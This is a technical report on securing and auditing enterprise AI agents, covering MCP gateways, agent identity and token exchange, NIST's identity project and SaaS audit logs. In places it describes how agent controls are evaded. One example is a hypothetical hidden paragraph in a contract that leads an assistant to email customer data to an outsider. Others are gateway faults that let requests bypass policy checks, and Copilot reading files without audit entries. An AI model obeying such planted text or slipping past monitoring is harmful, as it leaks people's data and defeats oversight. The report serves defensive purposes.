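| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | The tool, its arguments and the reply | Outside the toolkit | Open source, public preview (April 2026) |
| Snowflake Cortex AI Gateway | The user, their permissions and the requested action | No details at launch | Private preview (July 2026) |

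Okta concentrates on identity and credentials. Its *Every Agent Needs an Identity* describes a "virtual MCP server" that gathers tools from several real servers behind one address. For applications that support the Cross App Access protocol, Okta supplies short-lived proof of who is asking. For others, such as GitHub and Slack, it obtains the user's OAuth consent and handles the token. A customer can then cut off an agent in one place, without changing keys in every application. Okta's *Product Innovation* gives a release date ten weeks after the first research version. Okta doesn't describe rules on arguments, so a customer who wants the credit-limit rule may need a second product. Okta expects this, since it presents its gateway as a layer on top of the one a company already has.

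Okta is less fair to its competitors when it argues that a "traditional" MCP gateway cannot establish which agent acted for whom. One of Jausovec's policies for agentgateway lets only an account called `release-bot` use two tools, and requires a valid token to prove the caller's identity. A gateway can therefore establish which agent acted if the tokens identify the agent, which depends on the identity provider, not the gateway.

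agentgateway has the most complete public documentation of the four. It can also leave the decision to another program, as Posta demonstrates with Microsoft's toolkit. Before each call, and again after the reply, agentgateway sends the content to a policy server that runs the toolkit. The toolkit can allow the call, deny it, issue a warning, refer it to a person or rewrite the content, for example by removing personal data from a record. If the policy server is down, agentgateway refuses the call by default. An administrator can reverse that setting, which keeps agents working through an outage with nobody checking them.

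Microsoft's toolkit can run inside the agent's program or as a separate proxy, and it has the best documented rules for tool-call arguments. Microsoft says evaluating a rule takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is negligible next to a run of the model. Microsoft is also unusually open about the toolkit's gaps. The toolkit does not track which API keys and tokens an agent holds. If a developer installs it and forgets to load a policy, it allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

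The proxy version has another gap that matters for customer data. It intercepts only `tools/call` messages and passes all other MCP traffic through unchanged. MCP servers can also offer documents as "resources", which an agent reads with a different message. If the document store offers the contract this way, the policy's rules don't apply when the agent reads it.

Snowflake's product is the hardest to judge. Snowflake (2026) announced it in July as an integration of Natoma, an MCP gateway that enforces policy on individual tool calls. The company promised control over agents from Snowflake and other companies, a record of which systems an agent used and in what order, and spending limits. All the gateway's listed features were in private preview at the time. In its general guide to such gateways, Snowflake recommends adding credentials when a call is made, but the launch post doesn't explain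 how this product handles them.

### Whether an API gateway would do

Many companies already run an API gateway, a proxy in front of their applications' APIs that checks callers, limits how often they can send requests, and routes those requests. Snowflake argues that this is not enough for agents, because an API gateway establishes whether a client may reach an address. A company with agents needs to know whether a particular agent may run a given tool with given arguments for a given user. Jausovec gives a technical reason, which is that all the tools on an MCP server share one address.

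That reason became much weaker in July, when the tool's name also moved into the headers (Suez, 2026, *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification*). An ordinary gateway can now block `delete_customer` with a header rule, at least for clients that have updated. It still can't apply the credit-limit rule, because the field's name is in the body.

The makers of API gateways have also added MCP features. Kong's *Secure MCP tools with OAuth2 and Okta* shows how to turn existing API endpoints into MCP tools and check the caller's token before each use. MuleSoft's *MCP Attribute-Based Access Control* documents a policy for MCP written in Cedar, a language for access rules. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* lists tool filtering and rules based on token claims. The argument therefore still holds against an API gateway that has only address rules,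 but a company may just need to upgrade the gateway it already has.

Snowflake's other argument is that agents chain calls in ways nobody planned. They do, but a gateway that judges one call at a time doesn't solve that problem. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that reads the customer list and then posts it to a public chat channel, under a policy that permits both actions. Posta says the design behind the toolkit keeps a history of calls and compares each call with the user's original request, but Microsoft lists rules for whole sequences of calls among the features it has yet to build.

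Snowflake also expects the gateway's log to show what the agent was trying to do. A tool call contains only the step that the model derived from the account manager's request. The gateway receives the request itself only if it also carries the agent's traffic to the model, which agentgateway can do.

### When the tool receives a different request

A gateway's decision gives little protection if the tool receives something other than what the gateway checked. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three ways this happened in agentgateway. Guan leads security at the device maker Wyze Labs and published the analysis in August on the website of the foundation that hosts agentgateway.

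One fault was in how agentgateway translates tool calls into web requests. It can present an ordinary web API as a set of MCP tools, so it has to build each request from the model's arguments. In early versions, an argument could alter parts of the request outside its own field. Another researcher had already found the same kind of fault in three other gateways (Higress, LiteLLM and Unla), so the mistake seems easy to make. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) dates the public advisory to 5 March. Since version 0.12.0, agentgateway has encoded the values so that they stay in their fields, and it accepts only the headers declared in the API's description.

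The second fault Guan found was in how agentgateway inspected large requests. Gateways limit how much of a request they hold in memory. When a request exceeded the limit, agentgateway passed only the first part to its rules, without marking it as incomplete, and then forwarded the whole request to the server. A rule against certain content could therefore miss that content if it appeared later in the request. From version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the full body fails if the gateway doesn't have it. This only partly fixed the problem, because a "deny" rule that fails does not block anything, and the project advised administrators to use "allow" or "require" rules instead. agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.6 describe a simpler fix, which is to reject any MCP request above the limit.

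The third fault affected sessions in older versions of MCP. A client could open a session with one server and continue it at an address meant for another. agentgateway then sent the call to the first server but applied the second server's rules, so a call to a server with strict rules could pass under lenient ones. The project rated the fault's severity 8.1 out of 10. Version 1.4.0 stores the chosen server with each session and rejects requests that don't match. The check is still necessary for clients that haven't moved to the July revision.

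These faults affect the gateway's log as well as its decisions. Suppose a translation fault had turned the lookup of C-4471 into a different request to the CRM. The log would contain `get_customer`, C-4471 and "allowed", and an investigator would conclude that the agent had read one record. With the session fault, the log could show a call as allowed under rules that weren't meant for the server that received it. A company can catch such errors by also logging the requests the gateway sends onward, or by comparing the gateway's log with the CRM's own.

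The July headers create another possible mismatch. A gateway may allow or block a call based on the tool name in the header while the server runs the tool named in the body, so one of them has to check that the names match.

Guan doesn't report that anyone exploited these faults. Outsiders can examine agentgateway in such detail because the project published its fixes, tests and advisories. Anyone buying a commercial gateway should ask the vendor how it handles translated requests, oversized bodies and reused sessions, and test the answers before trusting the log.

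## The case for giving every agent its own identity

An agent gateway, a web gateway and the CRM can record which agent made a call only if the agent's token identifies it. Standards bodies and identity providers, which run sign-in services for other companies, therefore want companies to decide how to identify agents before they decide where to monitor them. They argue that a security team can't interpret any log properly until it knows which agent acted and for whom.

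Suppose customer data leaks, and the CRM's log shows that the account manager's account read 4,000 records on Tuesday night. Her AI assistant uses the same account, so the log doesn't show which of them read the records. If she did, the company should suspend her access. If the assistant did, someone may have fed it malicious instructions, and her colleagues' assistants may be at risk too.

Identity also covers agents that network inspection misses, because they too need a token to use the CRM. If the company's identity provider issues that token, the company can limit it, refuse it or stop renewing it, wherever the agent runs. Zero-trust tools depend on identity even more, because they allow or block each request largely based on who is making it. When an agent uses an employee's credentials, these tools apply the employee's rules to the agent.

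NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends treating agents as "first-class entities". Each would have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. According to the post, people already commonly share their own passwords with agents, and doing so is a bad idea in every context.

### One lookup under three arrangements

Suppose the assistant looks up customer C-4471 at 10:14. The CRM's log entry depends on the credential the assistant uses. In a simplified log, the three usual arrangements would produce these lines:

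```
Employee's token
10:14:07 user=account.manager action=read record=C-4471

Shared service account
10:14:07 user=svc-sales-ai action=read record=C-4471

Own identity, acting for the employee
10:14:07 user=account.manager agent=sales-assistant action=read record=C-4471
```

When an agent uses an employee's token, the log entry is the same as if she had clicked the button herself. Some applications also log the OAuth client (the program that received the token), which would show the assistant product but not which of several agents she had built with it. If she copied an API key from her account into the agent's settings, the log may not show even the product.

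In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out running an agent under a person's identity because it confuses the logs and lets the agent reach everything the person can. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, similarly said in October that he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

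A shared service account at least separates software from people. But every agent that uses the account produces the same entry, which doesn't show who asked for the record. A gateway that uses one CRM credential for all agents causes the same problem, and an investigator would have to match the gateway's log with the CRM's by time and customer number.

When the agent has its own identity, the CRM can record both the agent and the account manager it works for, and apply both sets of permissions. It can then let the account manager delete customers but block the agent from doing so. A network proxy could not reliably enforce that rule when the agent worked in her browser.

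| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | How to cut off this agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's token | Everything the token allows her to reach | Revoke its OAuth grant, or replace a copied key everywhere she uses it |
| Shared service account | Everything the account can reach | Not possible in the CRM without stopping the other agents |
| Own identity | Only what both she and the agent may reach | Disable the agent's identity |

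Thakker would give every agent its own identity and add an employee's identity only when the agent is doing a task for that person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it should run under its own identity alone, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. A renewal agent started by a timer would also run this way. Its log entries would include no employee's identity, so the company needs a separate record of who is responsible for it.

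### How token exchange works

A harness can get a token that identifies both parties through token exchange, an extension of OAuth from 2020. It starts with two tokens. One identifies the account manager, who has signed in to the assistant, and the other identifies the assistant itself. The harness sends both to the company's authorization server and asks for a new token to use at the CRM. Without the fields that state each token's type, the request contains:

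```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (the account manager's token)
actor_token   = (the assistant's token)
audience      = https://crm.example.com
scope         = customers.read
```

The server validates both tokens and checks whether company policy lets this assistant act for this employee. If it does, the server issues a token with claims such as these:

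```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://crm.example.com",
  "sub": "account.manager",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" },
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": "(ten minutes after issue)"
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the person the agent is working for, and `act` identifies the agent. The token only allows reading customers in the CRM, and it expires after ten minutes. If the authorization server leaves out `act`, the assistant is impersonating the account manager and the CRM can't tell them apart. The CRM also has to read `act` and copy it into its log. If it records only the outer `sub`, the entry will look the same as if the assistant had used the account manager's own token.

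Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several people in one task and pass work to subagents. If the assistant asks a second agent to fetch and summarise the contract, the token can name the second agent as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside it. Under the standard, the document store must base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims, such as the user and the scope. Earlier actors are listed only for information. A token also has only one `sub`, so an agent working for two account managers needs a separate token for each.

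Several newer specifications address parts of this. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's identity provider confirm an employee's identity to another company's application, and Okta's Cross App Access builds on it. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that each one can receive fewer rights than the one before. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) deals with how programs identify themselves across different systems. In August, NIST still described WIMSE and the identity assertion grant as emerging standards.

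DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), a finished standard, helps with stolen tokens. The harness signs each request with a private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. Thakker also recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it. He warns that a short-lived token offers little protection if the refresh token is stored next to it, since a thief could steal the refresh token and keep renewing access.

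### What a zero-trust service can check

A ZTNA service considers the time of day and an employee's identity, device and location when deciding whether to admit her. Some of these checks have to change for agents. An agent can't approve a prompt on a phone, so it has to prove its identity with a key, a certificate or a signed token. SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, is one way to supply these. The time of day is less informative for an agent that works through the night. Location may still help, because a token issued to a server in Frankfurt should not be used from anywhere else.

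The device check needs the most rethinking. If the agent runs on a managed laptop, the service can still check that the laptop is up to date. For an agent in the cloud, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes a short-lived identity tied to facts that the service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The service would check these facts again at every critical operation, so an altered agent would lose access. A company that rents its model would need the AI provider to supply the model's signature.

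Microsoft documents such checks most concretely, in a product called Conditional Access. It applies a company's rules when a user or program asks Microsoft's identity service, Entra, for access. Microsoft offers templates that block agents it rates as high-risk, and separate templates for agents that work alone and agents that act for a user. The company could let the sales assistant into the CRM when it acts for the account manager and refuse it when it acts alone.

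A tool designed around browser sign-in may not work for agents at all. In May 2026, Microsoft documented that agent identities could not use Entra's sign-in pages, which ruled out the usual forms of single sign-on. Agents had to reach workplace applications through APIs. A company that relies on single sign-on to control access to its CRM would need a separate way to control agents' access, with its own rules.

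As with employees, the CRM still has to decide whether an admitted agent may read one record or 4,000.

### The NIST project

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, described five areas of work:

| Area | Aim | Example in the renewal task |
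|---|---|---|
| Identification | Distinguish agents from people | The CRM recognises the sales assistant as an agent |
| Authorization | Grant rights to agents and decide requests by their identity | The assistant may read customers but not delete them |
| Delegation | Link an agent to a specific user | The token identifies the account manager as well |
| Logging | Link actions and their outcomes to the agent | The entry contains the agent, the record and the result |
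| Data flow | Track where prompts and other inputs came from | A record shows which parts of the email came from the contract |

The last area goes well beyond ordinary access control. It would help an investigator find out whether an instruction came from the account manager or from text inside the contract.

One of the paper's hard questions for the public was how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Another concerned data that an agent combines from several sources. In the renewal task, the emailed summary draws on both the customer's record and the contract, but the account manager's colleague might have the right to see only the record. The token exchange for each lookup concerns the account manager's rights, so it doesn't determine what the colleague is allowed to receive.

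NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 responses. It followed its August blog post with ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require each agent to have a separate, accountable identity that the company can trace to whoever launched the agent. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

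The project has so far produced advice rather than a tested design. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference listing for 10 November, still described the demonstration as planned. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST intends to end the project with a practice guide based on commercial products in its laboratory. The guide will initially cover agents inside an organisation, because the concept paper leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

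### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft already issues agent identities on a large scale through Entra Agent ID, which is generally available. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new agent in Copilot Studio now receives an identity, with no way to opt out. Each identity can have a sponsor, an employee who answers for the agent. Microsoft can transfer that responsibility automatically when the sponsor changes roles or leaves, which addresses the problem of the timer-driven renewal agent.

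In November, Microsoft (2026) extended the identities to agents from other companies. Support for Salesforce Agentforce, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI, SAP, ServiceNow and several other platforms was in preview, and Microsoft expected to complete the rollout in December. It also said organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management product, since May. That figure counts registrations, so it doesn't show how many are active or how many use their own identity when they act.

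Microsoft's audit logs have improved during the year. In May, they did not distinguish agents from other identities by default, and an administrator had to look up each object's ID to find out what it was. Newer Microsoft documentation describes an `agentType` field, which contains `agenticAppInstance` for an individual agent, `agentIDuser` for a user account that belongs to an agent, and `notAgentic` for ordinary people and programs. Another field links the agent to its blueprint, the template that many agents may share.

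Companies have to update their monitoring to benefit from this. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules do not recognise the new values. Entra's logs cover sign-ins and directory changes, so they would show that the sales assistant obtained access but not that it read C-4471. An investigator would need to join them with the CRM's log to see that.

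### Agents that run on their creators' access

Current practice is often far from what NIST recommends. The best available figures come from a November 2026 report by Nudge Security, which sells software for finding the cloud and AI tools a company uses. The report, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, uses anonymised data from customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half of these organisations had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own console and permissions.

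Some platforms gave agents dedicated accounts, but an agent often used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built it, or a team's shared connection. Nudge Security says its customers' logs then show the employee, which makes it hard to separate her actions from her agent's. The agent may also keep its access after she changes roles.

Nudge Security also found at least one OpenAI integration in 67% of organisations and at least one Anthropic integration in 74%. Google Workspace was the most common application at the other end. Most of the integrations were OAuth grants that an employee had approved. (Attackers exploited such grants in the 2025 Salesloft Drift theft.)

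These figures describe one vendor's customers, who may worry more about unapproved tools than other companies do, or have more of them. Help Net Security gives no sample size and no percentage for agents using borrowed credentials, so "often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. The median of seven leaves out organisations without agents and includes only agents that Nudge Security could detect. The report is good evidence that the practice is common among these customers, but it doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

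Agents inside SaaS applications are the hardest to bring under the identity model. When a sales manager builds an agent in the CRM, it runs on the CRM vendor's servers with her access. It doesn't need a token from the company's identity provider, so the company can't use the provider to give it an identity or block its access. *Service Dependencies* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's documentation from May, refers to "registry-only agents", which are known only from a list and have no associated identity in Entra.

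Microsoft's expansion to other platforms should shorten that list. But an entry in Microsoft's directory doesn't by itself change which account an Agentforce agent uses to read customer records in Salesforce. Salesforce has to record the agent's name in its own log. Until a vendor does this, the company can only inventory the agents in each application and find out whose access each one uses, as Nudge Security recommends.

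### Valid credentials and unwanted actions

Suppose the contract contains a hidden paragraph instructing AI assistants to email the customer's record to an outside address, and the model follows it. The mail service receives a valid token showing that the sales assistant is acting for the account manager and has permission to send email. It sends the message and records both names correctly, but the log doesn't show that the account manager never asked for that email.

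Thakker concedes that short-lived credentials and proxies that keep secrets away from the agent do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. In a comment on NIST's August post, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies argues that after a system has identified an agent and granted it access, it should also check that the agent has authority for the specific action, and block the action if it can't establish that. He doesn't explain how a mail service would find out what the account manager wanted.

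Narrower permissions would limit the damage. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, let a program request permission to do one particular thing, such as reading customer C-4471's record, instead of reading customer records in general. A token for the email could name the one colleague who should receive it. But the harness has to fill in the request, usually with details from the model. If the model is already following the hidden instruction, the harness will request permission to write to the outside address.

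The authorization server could then ask the account manager to approve the request. NIST warns that people who receive too many of these prompts start clicking "allow" without reading them, as they do when attackers flood them with sign-in notifications. If she approves the email without reading the request, the log will show her consent as well as her name, and an investigator will have even less reason to suspect the agent.

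## The case for relying on the SaaS applications' own records

If the account manager approves that email and the customer's record goes to the outside address, the mail service can still log the message because its own servers sent it. Every successful action in a SaaS application ends on the SaaS provider's servers, so that provider can record it whether the request came from a laptop, the company's cloud or an AI provider's servers. The CRM can log that it returned the customer's record, and the document store can log that it released the contract.

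Application records cover cloud-to-cloud connections that never reach the web gateway and direct API calls that bypass the agent gateway. A hijacked agent can't avoid these records by taking another route to the same data, and the company doesn't have to install anything on the agent's machine. If the agent is built into a CRM, the CRM's log may be the only record the company can get.

The application also knows the outcome of each call, which an agent gateway's log may lack. The CRM can log the record it returned.

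SaaS applications' records don't cover actions taken outside those applications, such as an agent deleting a file on a laptop. Each provider also decides which actions to log, in how much detail and for which customers, so the value of this approach varies greatly between applications.

### How an API-mode CASB collects the records

A company with hundreds of applications can't read each log separately, so it connects an API-mode CASB to the most important ones. In a typical connection, Cloudflare's CASB has been able to read a company's use of Claude since 21 May 2026 through the Compliance API, which Anthropic built to give customers records of their own activity (Cloudflare, 2026). Only the primary owner of the company's Claude account can turn this API on, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. An administrator then enters an access key in Cloudflare's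 dashboard and chooses what sensitive data to look for.

The broker scans chats, uploaded files, shared projects and Claude-generated documents. It lists its findings by severity, next to those from Microsoft 365 or Salesforce, and Cloudflare says the first ones appear within minutes. The May announcement doesn't list agent sessions, which Anthropic added to the API in August, so a customer who wants to monitor agents should check that the broker reads those sessions.

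The broker has to keep requesting new records. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains how a program can request, say, one hour of events at a time. Events such as chat creation and file uploads are available within a minute. But if Anthropic indexes an event after the program has read that event's hour, the event won't appear in any later hour's results. Anthropic therefore advises overlapping the periods by a few minutes and discarding duplicates. All the programs that read one company's records share a limit of 600 requests a minute. Anthropic lists more than fifty security products that can use the API.

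Recording begins only when the company enables the API, so enabling it after an incident provides no ordinary activity events from before that day.

Other providers' records can arrive much later. Microsoft says audit log entries for core services such as Exchange and SharePoint typically take 60 to 90 minutes to appear, but it doesn't guarantee a time, and entries for other services may take longer. Salesforce's *Analyze Agentforce Audit Logs*, a training exercise, gives a delay of about 60 minutes for data on its Agentforce agents. If the agent sent the email at 10:14 and the delay was 90 minutes, the entry would appear at 11:44, and the broker would still have to fetch and scan it.

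By then the company can usually only limit the damage. It can revoke the agent's OAuth grant, remove a public link to a file, or restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't recall an email from a stranger's inbox. Cloudflare's customers can turn a finding into a rule on its web gateway within minutes, but the rule stops only later uploads that pass through the gateway.

The provider has more options because it can check a request before carrying it out. Salesforce sells transaction security policies that can block an agent's query if it covers an unusually large amount of data. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes its inference hooks, which send each prompt they cover to the customer's own security server, and the server can refuse the prompt before the model runs. Both are inline controls inside the provider's service, so a company can use them only where the provider offers them.

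A company that relies on a provider's security controls also has to notice when the provider changes them. On 1 July 2026, Microsoft moved the real-time protection rules in Agent 365 to a new settings page. Rules that customers had set to block stopped blocking that day, and customers had to create them again.

### What the records show about agents

Suppose the account manager asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to summarise the contract, which the company keeps in SharePoint. Under the schema that Microsoft publishes, a simplified entry in the Microsoft 365 audit log would be:

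```
{
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "AgentName": "SalesAgent",
  "AccessedResources": [{
    "Action": "Read",
    "Name": "Contract-C-4471.docx",
    "XPIADetected": false
  }],
  "Messages": [
    { "ID": "(number)", "isPrompt": true },
    { "ID": "(number)", "isPrompt": false }
  ]
}
```

The full entry also records the user, the time and the file's sensitivity label. Its `XPIADetected` field shows whether Microsoft's detector found instructions to the model hidden in the document, so it could flag the malicious paragraph in the contract if the detector recognised it.

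The entry has a number for her prompt but not the text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says Microsoft omits the text for privacy and security reasons. An investigator can get the prompt through eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal cases. For agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate data-security product, DSPM for AI, "attempts to retrieve" the text.

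Copilot Studio also sends Agent 365 a more detailed stream that includes tool arguments and responses. It arrives within minutes, but according to Microsoft it covers only sessions in which the user has signed in and leaves out any agent whose name is longer than 42 characters. For agents from other companies, Microsoft receives only what their developers choose to send. Customers used to get threat detection and activity investigation for Copilot Studio agents with Defender for Cloud Apps, Microsoft's CASB, but since July these features have required an Agent 365 licence.

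Anthropic provides much more of the conversation. In August it extended the Compliance API to Claude Code and to Cowork, its agent for office work (Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). The records contain the user's prompts, the model's replies, and each tool call with its inputs and the text of its result (Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*). By default, Anthropic cuts each input and piece of result text to 10,000 bytes, but a customer can request up to about 1 MiB of each.

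If the account manager's assistant is Cowork, a reviewer could read the session transcript, which includes her request, the lookup of C-4471, the returned record and the email. The CRM's log contains only the lookup. The transcript would help the reviewer see that she never asked for an email to an outside address. But Anthropic masks nothing in the transcript, so it also includes any passwords or personal data from the session, and by default Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' machines for six years.

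These transcripts omit the model's reasoning, images and the configuration of MCP servers. For a session on her laptop, they show only what went to and from the model, so they can miss what a script does after the agent starts it. Anthropic also excludes Claude Code sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. The gap is largest for companies that build their own agents. If the timer-driven renewal agent runs on the company's server and calls Claude with an API key, the Compliance API reports administrative events, such as the key's creation, but Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* confirms that it supplies no prompts or replies.

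Palo Alto Networks sells a product, SaaS Agent Security, that monitors agents across several providers. The company's *What's Supported with SaaS Agent Security?* lists ten platforms, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Agentforce and ChatGPT Enterprise. The product is mainly useful as an inventory. It collects details such as each agent's name, creator, publication date and users (*Onboard AI Agent Platforms to SaaS Agent Security*), and looks for risky settings, such as one that lets anyone use an agent without signing in.

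Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing SaaS Agent Security* also promises full auditability and a way to pause or terminate risky agents, but it doesn't list the fields that each platform supplies. For Copilot Studio, the setup instructions in the company's *SaaS Agent Security* give the product read-only access, which isn't enough to pause an agent. Users' identities appear only if the customer first sets up a second connector, according to the company's *Onboard Microsoft Copilot Studio to SaaS Agent Security*. Buyers should ask which platforms let the product stop an agent and what further permissions it needs to do so.

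Salesforce logs agent activity in two places. Its Event Monitoring product logs an agent's API activity and the records and fields the agent retrieves. According to Salesforce, Agentforce session tracing captures the user's input, the planner's decisions, the actions and the final output. A company needs both logs to learn what data an agent read and what led it to do so.

Exporting the traces is still awkward. According to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, each request can export only one session, which must have started in the previous 72 hours. If the security team notices on Tuesday a problem that occurred on Friday morning, it has to look for the trace in Data 360 instead, the Salesforce database that stores it.

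The table compares the records as the companies describe them. "Not specified" means that the company's introduction to the product leaves the point open.

| | Microsoft 365 audit log | Anthropic session transcripts | Palo Alto Networks SaaS Agent Security | Salesforce Event Monitoring | Agentforce session trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Message number only | Text | Not specified | Not specified | Text |
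| Tool name | Plugin name | Yes, with inputs | Not specified | API and code activity | Actions |
| Data touched | Files, emails and sites | Text of tool results | Not specified | Records and fields | What appears in the traced steps |
| Agent identity | Agent's ID, name and version | User and Claude product only | Agent's name and creator | Agentforce agents' activity | By session |
| Delay | Typically 60 to 90 minutes for core services | Typically minutes | "Real-time" | "Near real-time" | About 60 minutes for Agentforce audit data |
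| Licence | Audit (Standard), with extra charges for non-Microsoft AI | Claude Enterprise | Its own, or a CASB licence that includes it | Event Monitoring | Agentforce and Data 360 |

The agent fields in the SaaS applications' records mostly describe agents on the provider's own platform, so an outside agent using an employee's token may still appear only as the employee.

### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

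On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, was testing a feature that relied on Microsoft's audit log. He asked Copilot to summarise files and checked whether the log recorded the access. He reported in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned a summary, but the log did not name the file.

Korman found that a user could cause this deliberately, and that it also happened by chance. A departing employee could therefore have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual evidence, and an honest employee could have done so unknowingly.

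Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman it would complete the fix on 17 August. It didn't assign a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

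Customers didn't have to install anything for the log to be fixed from then on, but they still had a reason to know about the problem. A company that used Copilot before the fix can't conclude that Copilot didn't read a file just because the file is missing from the log for that period. This matters most to organisations such as hospitals, which may have to show who saw a patient's data. A CASB would not have helped, because it reads the same log.

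Microsoft had another logging gap within weeks. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed an agent's settings and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged did not appear: publishing an agent, sharing it, changing how users sign in to it and changing its logging. Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, but in November the researchers again found two missing. By March 2026 one or both still appeared only occasionally, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

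Pistachio and Datadog both sell products that use these logs, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but Microsoft confirmed and fixed the original faults. Pistachio and Datadog found the gaps by performing a known action and looking for its entry, which any customer can do. Datadog's experience suggests repeating the test regularly, since an entry that appeared in October was missing in November.

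### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' Salesforce systems through OAuth. Between March and June 2025, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform and stole the tokens for these connections, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In August they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders exported the data with the agent product's credentials, and the Drift agent itself did nothing unusual.

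Google's security researchers reported in an advisory on 26 August that the thieves had taken data from at least 8 to 18 August and then searched it for passwords and access keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The thieves deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but this did not affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues told companies to review Event Monitoring for the account that Drift used, the Drift application's sign-ins, and the events that record each query's text. Companies had to open a support case with Salesforce to get the thieves' exact queries.

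Cloudflare was one of the victims, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The thieves log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with a stolen credential |
| 13 August | They list the types of data and query support cases |
| 14 August | They count accounts, contacts and users, and look up the API's limits |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | They export the text of support cases in just over three minutes, then delete the job |
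| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The timeline is good evidence for keeping application records. The thieves sent their requests to Salesforce from rented servers, so the requests never crossed Cloudflare's own network, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft to the second from the logs that remained.

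But Cloudflare began its response only when the two vendors contacted it, six days after the export. The delay in Salesforce's logs can't explain this, because the thieves had access for more than four days before the export. Even an entry that arrived 90 minutes late would have left plenty of time to revoke the token. The entries also contained warning signs. An integration for a website chat agent had signed in from a new address, counted the company's users and checked how much data it could request. Unlike Copilot's log, these entries contained the information an investigator needed, but no one acted on it in time.

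Cloudflare sells a cloud access security broker (CASB) that works with Salesforce. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that two of Cloudflare's competitors, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, also lost data. Cloudflare doesn't say in its account whether its CASB was monitoring the affected system, so the theft is weak evidence against the product. It is better evidence that expertise in cloud security doesn't ensure that someone acts on a suspicious log entry.

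The advisory doesn't explain what first revealed the theft. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the affected companies. A provider is well placed to notice such a campaign because it can see the same unusual queries in many customers' systems, while each customer sees only its own.

Even the investigators initially missed a part of the breach that nobody could have found in Salesforce's logs. Salesloft had said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August.

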